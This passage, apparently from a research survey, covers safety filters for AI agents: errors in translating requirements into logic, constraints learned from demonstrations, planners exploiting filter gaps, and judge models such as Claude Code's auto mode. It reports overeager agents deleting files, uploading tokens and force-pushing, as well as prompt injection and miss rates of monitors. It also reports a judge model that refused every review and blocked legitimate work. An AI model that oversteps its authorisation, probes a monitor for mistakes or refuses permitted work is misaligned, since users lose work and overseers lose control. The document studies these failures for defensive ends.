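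The more favourable findings are no better established. The review also gives a "very low" rating to the claim that filters such as AgentSpec and Agent-C achieve full conformance in restricted settings.

The review's main search ended in May 2026, before the studies of database checks, general rules and outdated information appeared. These studies broaden the evidence, but none repeats Sah's experiment. The review may also have missed earlier evidence. One person selected its 38 studies. The researchers repeated the search in September and found ten older studies that three of them agreed should have been included.

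## Learning the requirement from text or examples

People wrote the requirements for most of the filters described so far, and for Soteria they corrected a language model's draft clause by clause. This work requires reading and writing formal logic, which few people can do. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people used temporal-logic specifications to judge whether a system would behave safely. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently understandable, and that experts overestimated how understandable they were.

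Other requirements are hard to write down in any language. A driver who always gives cyclists enough room may be unable to state the right distance for every speed and width of road, but can demonstrate it. Researchers therefore try to derive requirements automatically, either by translating ordinary language into logic or by inferring rules from examples of good behaviour. The resulting filter may make only rare mistakes, but a planner that looks for the best action the filter permits can make those mistakes frequent.

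### Translating ordinary language into logic

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Its main evidence is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which language models had to describe a task's starting situation and goal in PDDL, a language that planning programs can read. The tasks were of three simple kinds: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

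One task can have many correct descriptions, so comparing the text with a reference answer is not enough. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that turns each description into a graph of objects and facts about them. The program adds any facts that the goal implies, then checks whether the objects can be paired so that the two graphs are identical.

GPT-4o's translations followed the grammar of PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases, and a planner could solve 94.4 per cent of them, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task. A test that checked only whether a planner could find a solution would have accepted almost four times as many translations as it should. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples from the benchmark, did best, with 34.2 per cent describing the right task. In many of the errors, the models added object types that these versions of the tasks do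 not use, probably because they had learned from versions that do.

Newer models have done much better on the easier task of translating only the goal. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals for video game testing and other planning problems. The models answered 92 to 96 per cent correctly. For half of the goals, the correct answer was to say that the vocabulary provided could not express them. Each model still produced a formula for two to four of these 45 goals, and a filter built from such a formula would enforce something that nobody had asked for.

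Safety requirements usually need temporal logic. Accuracy in translating text into it varies so widely that a company can't infer the accuracy on its own policy from a published figure. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system built for this kind of translation. On the paper's own, larger test, 93.7 per cent of the system's formulas were grammatical, but only 27.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best general-purpose model on that test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4 per cent on meaning.

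### A valid formula with the wrong meaning

One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows an operator to override an automatic system manually, except under two special conditions. Only 17 per cent of the models' attempts at it were correct. Treating the two conditions as one, called "restricted", a typical wrong answer amounts to

G(¬restricted → override permitted).

The formula means that at every step, if conditions are not restricted, the system permits an override. This sounds like the original sentence, but it allows the system to do anything under restricted conditions, because an "if" formula is true whenever its first part is false.

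| Conditions | Override | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Permitted | met | true |
| Normal | Refused | violated | false |
| Restricted | Refused | met | true |
| Restricted | Permitted | violated | true |

The last row is the dangerous case because a monitor that enforced this formula perfectly would allow every override that the policy forbids and log no violations. The formula is missing G(restricted → ¬override permitted).

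Small words cause similar trouble elsewhere. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of requirements from two aerospace systems, reports that GPT-4o read "unless" as a plain "not" when the word meant "until a certain condition occurs".

A mistranslation can also block too much. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model turned a customer-service policy into rules for tool calls. It turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could satisfy it.

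*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* points out that a filter cannot recover a condition that the translator left out. A rule that permits too much may go unnoticed until someone does what the original requirement forbids, whereas a rule that blocks everything attracts complaints.

### Checking the translation

Some faulty rules are easy for a program to detect. Yu and colleagues check each rule against the tool descriptions. For example, a rule might block the only tools that could satisfy its own condition, or refer to an input that the tool does not have. These checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 per cent of those for a shop.

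They also run the surviving rules on records of an agent that worked without a filter. In a trial domain, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9 per cent of the relevant calls in successful runs. With the final rules in place, the share of data-changing calls that violated policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop.

Checks of this kind find rules that cannot work or that block too much, but they are poor at finding rules that permit too much. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, a rule weaker than the policy clause behind it let an attacker add a calendar entry. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) give the example of a sentence that lets a user see a patient's medical identifier but is translated into a well-formed rule that gives access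 to the patient's whole record. An earlier system's five structural tests caught only 9.2 per cent of errors of this type when its developers inserted them on purpose.

Habib and colleagues use a system that translates English sentences into rules. To check each rule, they translate it back into English and have a language model judge whether the original sentence states it. The system translated 95.7 per cent of 714 sentences about access rights faithfully and made errors in the other 31. The check sent 10.5 per cent of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 with errors.

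If the reviewers corrected all 26, five faulty sentences would remain, or 0.7 per cent. But a policy contains many sentences, and one bad rule may cause harm. *PolicyGuard* counted 43 requirements in the airline policy discussed earlier. If each translation had a 95.7 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, all 43 would be right only 15 per cent of the time. With the review, that would rise to about 74 per cent.

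Another check is to translate the same sentence several times and see whether the translations agree. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2 and a temporal logic for signals that vary over time. When the translations disagreed, 77.8 per cent were wrong, but 37.5 per cent were still wrong when they agreed, because a model may misread a sentence the same way every time. Combining repetition with back-translation separated correct translations from incorrect ones better than either check alone, but far from perfectly.

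People can correct a translated requirement as well as approve or reject it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a system that shows the user how it translated each fragment of a sentence and lets the user correct those translations. The corrections raised accuracy from 44.4 to 86.1 per cent. However, the user needs to understand the fragments, and *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that a tool will apply a property even if the people who wrote it misunderstand it.

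Sometimes there is no single right answer to check against. In the test data that Wang and colleagues used, 114 instructions had conflicting reference formulas. Someone has to decide what an ambiguous instruction should mean, because comparing it with a formula cannot settle that.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People can also show the agent how to behave instead of describing a requirement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines its field as inferring the unstated constraints that experts obey from records of what the experts do. The problem is the inverse of ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and constraints and looks for the best behaviour, because here the reward and good behaviour are given and the constraints have to be found.

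Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this in terms of probability. Let ξ be a path and R(ξ) the total reward it earns. They assume that a demonstrator usually, but not always, chooses a path with a high reward. If C is the set of constraints, the probability of an allowed path is

P(ξ | C) = e^(R(ξ)) / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of e^(R(ξ)) over all the paths that C allows. A path that breaks a constraint has probability zero. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of N such terms.

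The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so the only way to make the demonstrations more probable is to shrink Z(C) by forbidding other paths. The best explanation is therefore the set of constraints that rules out as much likely behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the experts did. For example, if every driver takes a long way round, a closed road on the short route would explain why.

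Choosing the constraints that best explain the demonstrations would, taken literally, forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains the most. They stop when the next constraint would improve the fit too little.

The method also relies on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations. People may walk round a lawn because a rule forbids crossing it or because they dislike wet shoes. Researchers therefore generally assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations.

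### A forbidden cell or an unused one

Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically, on this grid:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| Start | X | Goal |

The robot loses 3 points for each move and never visits a cell twice. The shortest route, through X, takes two moves. In ten demonstrations, an expert instead takes four moves, going through D, E and F.

The formula above gives the expert's route a probability of about 0.25 per cent if X is allowed and 99.3 per cent if X is forbidden. Ten such demonstrations are overwhelming evidence that the robot must not enter X.

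The expert never went to B, but any route through B takes at least six moves, so the expert had no reason to go there. The probability of ten identical four-move demonstrations is 0.993¹⁰, or about 93 per cent, if B is allowed, and 100 per cent if B is forbidden as well, because no other route remains. The demonstrations therefore fit both explanations almost equally well.

A learner that prefers fewer constraints will not forbid B. If B is the top of a staircase, this causes no trouble while the robot travels from Start to Goal. But when someone asks it to carry a parcel from A to C, the shortest route goes through B, and the learned filter permits it. A learner that forbids every unvisited cell would avoid the stairs, but it would also block A and C, so the robot could not deliver the parcel.

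Scobee and Sastry's experiment shows the same effect. They simulated 100 demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. Their method found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so the demonstrations would rarely have included it even without the ban.

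They also learned the reward from people crossing a space with no obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The method located the obstacle but marked only some of the cells it covered, though these made visits to the rest unlikely. It also wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

More recent methods learn more from the same demonstrations. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) first learns how a robot moves and then simulates small variations on what the expert did. If the expert made the best allowed choice, any variation that would have scored higher must break a constraint. The method treats each such variation as an example of forbidden behaviour, although no robot carried it out.

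In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the unsafe region that each method predicted with the true one. The score was the area where the two regions overlapped divided by the area covered by at least one of them, so a perfect prediction would score 1. Their method scored 0.707 on average, against 0.425 for the best earlier method. This is a large improvement, but if the two regions were the same size, a prediction that scored 0.707 would still miss about 17 per cent of the unsafe region.

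### How a planner finds the filter's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then gave the maps to a planner, which looked for a route through the cells that each map marked as safe. These are the results for one of the mazes, with the return measuring task performance (closer to zero is better):

| Map | Time spent breaking the true constraint | Return |
|---|---|---|
| True map | 6.0% | −68.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.3% | −62.4 |
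| Best earlier method (ICSDICE) | 20.9% | −56.4 |
| Another earlier method (SMODICE) | 23.0% | −45.6 |

Even with the true map, the robot sometimes cut corners while following its route. With the learned maps, the robot scored higher the more often it broke the constraint. The ranking was the same in two of the other three mazes. A gap in the map can create a shortcut, which a planner that optimizes the route will use. Selecting a map by task performance alone would therefore favor the one that allowed the most violations.

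This selection effect can be strong. Suppose a planner can choose between 1,000 acceptable options and 1,000 forbidden ones. The learned filter passes every acceptable option, and it passes each forbidden one independently with probability 0.001. The probability that at least one forbidden option passes is about 63 per cent. The calculation is the same as for 1,000 slightly risky steps under a shield, but here the whole risk arises in a single decision.

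On average, the filter lets through one forbidden option along with the 1,000 acceptable ones. A planner that chose among them at random would pick a forbidden option about once in 1,000 decisions. But if forbidden options always score higher on the task, as shortcuts often do, a planner that takes the highest-scoring option will choose a forbidden one whenever the same filter lets any through, which happens 63 per cent of the time.

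The risk grows with the number of forbidden options that score higher than the best acceptable one:

| Higher-scoring forbidden options | Chance that the planner chooses one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A planner that searches more widely can therefore make an unchanged filter less reliable, even without intending to get round the rules. The airline agent that upgraded a booking and then cancelled it may just have been looking for a way to give the customer what they wanted.

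The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is rarely true. If the filter made the same decision about all 1,000 forbidden options, passing them all with probability 0.001, the risk would be only 0.1 per cent. Real filters probably fall between these two cases. However, a learned filter may make more mistakes on unfamiliar options, and options that score unusually well may be unusual in other ways. The filter would then miss forbidden options more often among those the planner prefers than it does on average.

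This is why accuracy on test data overstates reliability in use. In the example, the filter classifies 99.95 per cent of the 2,000 options correctly, but that figure counts every option equally, when only the one the planner chooses matters in use. Even a filter that stopped all of 3,000 forbidden options drawn at random could have this problem, because the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate was below about 0.001, the rate in the example.

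### Retraining, abstaining and calibrating

One response is to let the planner find the filter's mistakes and then train the filter on them. Many constraint-learning methods already work this way. They find the best behaviour under the current constraints, compare it with the experts' behaviour, adjust the constraints and repeat. Doing this in a simulator or a learned model, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids real accidents.

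Retraining removes the mistakes the planner has found, but the planner then searches among those that remain. To reduce the risk in the example from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.00001. Confirming this rate by random testing would require testing about 300,000 forbidden options without a miss.

More training on the same data also can't show whether B is a staircase, because that takes new information. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses start and goal positions for new demonstrations to reveal the most about uncertain constraints. On the small grid, a sensible choice would be to ask the expert to go from A to C. If the expert took the four-move detour through D, E and F instead of the two-move route through B, then B would almost certainly be forbidden.

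A filter can also abstain when it is uncertain, by blocking the option or asking a person. This works for mistakes that show detectable uncertainty, such as translations that change from one attempt to the next. It doesn't help when the filter is confident and wrong. Abstaining can concentrate the planner's choices on options the filter confidently misjudges, because those are the only forbidden options that still pass.

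Statistical calibration sets the point at which the filter should abstain. Wang and colleagues take translations whose correctness they already know and give each a score for how suspicious it looks. They then choose the most lenient threshold that keeps the estimated risk within a limit α. Their theorem guarantees that, on average,

P(the system accepts the translation and the translation is wrong) ≤ α.

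With an error limit of 10 per cent, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of the translations into the signal logic. The limit applies to all incoming sentences, including those the system declines to translate, so more than 10 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong. If 10 per cent of all sentences led to an accepted but wrong formula, about 29 per cent of the accepted formulas (10 / 34.7) would be wrong.

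The theorem also requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order makes no difference. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails by calibrating on sentences of one difficulty and testing on sentences of another. The risk exceeded the 10 per cent limit in all six combinations, ranging from 10.9 to 15.1 per cent. A preliminary check that set unusual sentences aside brought the risk back below the limit in four of the six.

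A planner breaks this assumption more systematically, because the options it chooses depend on the filter's mistakes. In the example, calibrating on a random sample of options would suggest that the filter misses one forbidden option in 1,000, but calibrating on the options the planner chose would show that 63 per cent of them were forbidden. The second estimate would hold only while the planner, the tasks and the filter stayed the same, and raising the threshold changes the filter. Calibrating on the planner's choices also wouldn't correct the filter's mistakes. If the filter's scores can't separate forbidden options from acceptable ones, meeting a strict limit requires rejecting almost everything.

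## A language model as the filter: Claude Code's auto mode

A language model can also judge each proposed action directly, so nobody has to turn the requirement into a formula or a map first. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has such a filter, called auto mode. The agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and a separate judge model reviews the riskier actions before they take effect.

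Claude Code used to ask its user to approve every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to set up, or by switching off the checks.

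Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended isolated environments because the judge might allow some risky actions. On 14 August, the company began making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. The current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

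The judge mainly targets overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Other companies' agents are overeager too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared four agents on the same harmless request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file. The judge should also stop honest mistakes and actions caused by prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page).

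### One tool call

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program. It may exist on the user's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both.

The agent starts by searching the project's files for mentions of old branches. Claude Code allows this immediately, because a fixed list permits tools that cannot change anything. Users can add rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode suspends user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because under such rules the most dangerous commands would never reach the judge.

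The agent then updates a list of branches in the project's notes. Auto mode allows most edits inside the project folder without sending them to the judge, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.

Then the agent proposes a command that deletes all the old branches on the shared server. The judge first runs a fast check, in which it answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A command that passes this check runs at once. The check flags this one, so the judge reviews the same material again and reasons before it decides.

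In this slower check, the judge looks first for a rule against the action, then for an exception, then for evidence that the user authorised it. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only their local branches.

In March the judge's instructions included more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging. Customers can change these rules, add exceptions and list the services they trust. The judge has to assess what a command would do rather than how it is worded.

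### What the judge reads

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the judge to a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that a branch is "definitely" its own when it has only guessed.

Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the judge's input, since hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. If the agent tries to follow it, the judge receives the attempt, which the user did not ask for, without the text of the page. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

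With this design, the judge often cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 4172 and the user never mentioned that number, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Soteria's rule monitor can distinguish these cases because it records the source of each value. Anthropic accepted this weakness in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

The company also tried giving the judge other inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the judge worse at handling overeager actions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

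The judge now receives a little more information than it did in March, including the project's standing instructions. If a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the judge.

### After a block

When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

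The limit matters because every new attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If the judge misses one forbidden action in six, three independent attempts would have about a 42 per cent chance of getting one through, although a judge that has blocked one action is likely to block a similar one. An agent that retries until something passes is searching for the judge's mistakes, like the planners in the previous section.

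An agent that runs unattended has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false blocks from ruining a long job, but repeated blocks no longer end the run.

### The March results

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak sensitive data.

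| Test set | Error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check reviews only what the fast check has flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. It therefore reduces false blocks but increases misses. Without it, the judge would have wrongly stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls instead of about 40. At that rate, an agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after roughly 235 harmless calls, and users would soon be approving actions by hand again.

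If overeager actions are rare, most of the remaining blocks may still be false alarms, but the agent deals with them so a person doesn't have to. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

The 17 per cent miss rate is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The rate on new actions might also be higher, because Anthropic used its collection of overeager actions to tune the fast check and to choose what the judge reads. The collection also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

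In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but treated vague consent as permission for a drastic act. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program. The agent then proposes a force push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server, and the judge allows it even though the user asked only for a clean-up. The judge also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

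As of March, Anthropic had not found a change to the judge's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. The current rules on consent are strict. To clear a block on a force push, a user must name the branch, and saying "you can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers only one action.

### Comparison with human approval

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, so it matters how many people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. The approval rate alone proves little, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

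The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published totals give the full breakdown:

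| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers' reviews to auto mode would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the judge missed. The testers also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The judge's results did not change with session length.

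The difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so a developer whose own work was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment supports the claim that people who face a long series of requests miss most of the dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews a single change to a company's main database, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes of that kind.

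The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false blocks. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it reported the results in an announcement explaining why it was making that product the default.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier tasks.

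### Tests by outside organisations

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The judge's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real work, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

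In the other test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on agents using three of Anthropic's models. None succeeded in auto mode, but on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the filter had little to stop. The effect of a filter was easier to measure with OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, whose automatic reviewer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the results for auto mode but wanted more independent confirmation.

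Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher miss rates when requests are ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The judge missed 70.3 per cent of the forbidden actions it checked and stopped 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. The overall miss rate was 81.0 per cent, which includes forbidden actions that auto mode allowed without consulting the judge.

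In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same requests to newer versions of three agents. Each agent's own judge reviewed the actions that the agent proposed:

| Agent | Forbidden actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
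| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these tasks, the three judges showed no clear ability to tell forbidden actions from acceptable ones. A useful judge should block a much larger share of the forbidden actions, but two of the three blocked a larger share of the acceptable ones. Chance could explain all the differences in the table.

### Rules that the user never stated

The main reason was that the judges lacked the relevant rule. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool results. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the judge approves.

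Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating its limits to each request and had the judges re-review the same actions. Claude Code's judge missed two of the 24 forbidden actions, compared with 16 when it re-reviewed them under the original requests. Its false block rate fell from 42 to 2 per cent. The miss rate fell from 92 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent for Codex, and from 80 to 20 per cent for Qwen Code.

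The added sentence helped the planners even more. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 per cent of tasks, up from 25 per cent.

Ordinary users cannot expect such large gains, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key. A user who forgets to mention ownership in the request may well forget it in a list of limits too. *Overeager Coding Agents* makes the related point that an agent given written limits only has to check its actions against them, whereas in normal use it has to infer the limits.

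A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's judge with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one. But the new judge had refused every request for the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues also tested nine models as judges, with and without tool results, under a common procedure. Adding tool results did not reduce misses overall with the original requests, but it reduced the miss rate from 9 to 2 per cent once the limits were stated. The miss rate fell most for cancelling jobs by number, from 60 to 4 per cent, because only an earlier tool result could show whose job it was.

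Giving Claude Code's judge these results would therefore help it apply a stated rule about ownership, but it would also expose the judge to any hostile text in them. Yang and colleagues did not test that risk. As a compromise, ordinary code could look up the owner and pass only that fact to the judge, much as Claude Code already does with unsaved work.

### Miss rates from different tests

Published miss rates for auto mode range from about 6 to 70 per cent, even when they count only actions that the judge checked:

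| Test | Forbidden actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks in coding work | 7% |
| Anthropic, August | Dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Actions beyond the limits of ambiguous requests | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions beyond the limits of ambiguous requests | 70.3% |

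Each test used a different mix of actions, so these figures do not show that the judge improved or got worse between tests. Suppose a judge misses 5 per cent of blatant violations and 60 per cent of ambiguous ones. Its expected miss rate is 10.5 per cent on a test with 90 blatant and 10 ambiguous violations, but 54.5 per cent if those proportions are reversed. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the different workload.

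The tests also define a forbidden action differently. Anthropic's set of overeager actions consists of actions someone had objected to, while the tests with ambiguous requests use an answer key to classify actions as forbidden, even when the user never stated the rule. Approving the deletion of a colleague's files counts as a miss under that key, although a judge who saw only the request could not be certain that the deletion was forbidden.

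Even the two tests that used the same requests are hard to compare, because the agents proposed different actions and Anthropic had changed the judge's model and rules between the tests. The judge's decisions also vary from one attempt to the next. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's judge review the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, a miss rate of between 42 and 67 per cent.

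### Google's plain-language policies

Google offers companies a similar filter called semantic governance policies, which was in preview as of November 2026. Anthropic wrote most of auto mode's rules, whereas Google's customers write their own. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a policy can contain up to 5,000 characters of plain English and can cover one tool or all of an agent's tools.

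When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway outside the agent holds the call while a judge model checks that it matches what the user asked for and complies with the company's policies. The judge also receives the conversation history. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a message that explains the denial.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent that works for a finance team. Its policy allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company email addresses until the official announcement, however urgent the request and however senior the person making it. The example has three cases:

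| Proposed action | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow | The address belongs to the company |
| Email the results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal account | Deny | The policy forbids it |
| Delete draft forecasts because of hidden text in a document | Deny | The user did not ask for it |

The judge applies the policy without translating it into a formal language, which avoids the translation errors described in the previous section. But without a formula, nobody can prove that a plan obeys the policy, and the judge may interpret the same words differently between calls. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends a dry run, in which the company reviews the verdicts before it enforces them.

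The judge also needs the facts a policy depends on. Sehrawat advises companies to put the date of the earnings announcement in the agent's instructions. If the company postpones the announcement and nobody updates the date, the judge could apply the policy correctly and still allow the results to go out too early.

Some rules do not need a judge. For example, one of the policies that Google Cloud suggests forbids automatic refunds of more than $75. Ordinary code can check this by comparing two numbers, and it will give the same answer every time. A judge is more useful for questions that no simple comparison can settle, such as whether an email reveals unreleased results. Google presents its policies as a way to supplement fixed access controls, not replace them. Similarly, Anthropic warns that when a user sets a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", Claude Code may drop that message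 when it shortens a long conversation. It advises users who need a hard guarantee to add a fixed rule that denies the action.

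## Bounding harm when the model of the world is uncertain

The judge model with an outdated announcement date and the braking filter on a wet road both fail because each relies on a single model of the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that keeps many models, weights them by the evidence, and blocks an action if any plausible model predicts too much harm. Unlike the probabilistic shields described earlier, this filter does not require knowing which model is correct.

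### Weighing hypotheses

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether to cross a frozen pond or go round it. It considers three hypotheses: the ice is thick, the ice has thin patches, or the ice is about to break. The harm probability is the chance that the proposed action leads to harm if a given hypothesis is true. Here it is the chance of falling through, which is 0.001 if the ice is thick, 0.05 if it has thin patches, and 0.9 if it is about to break.

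Each hypothesis starts with a weight called its prior. When an observation arrives, the filter multiplies each prior by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The new weights are called posteriors. For example, if all three priors are 1/3 and the probabilities of a drill reading under the three hypotheses are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the posteriors are also 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

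The simplest estimate of the risk is the weighted average:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0144, or about 1.4 per cent.

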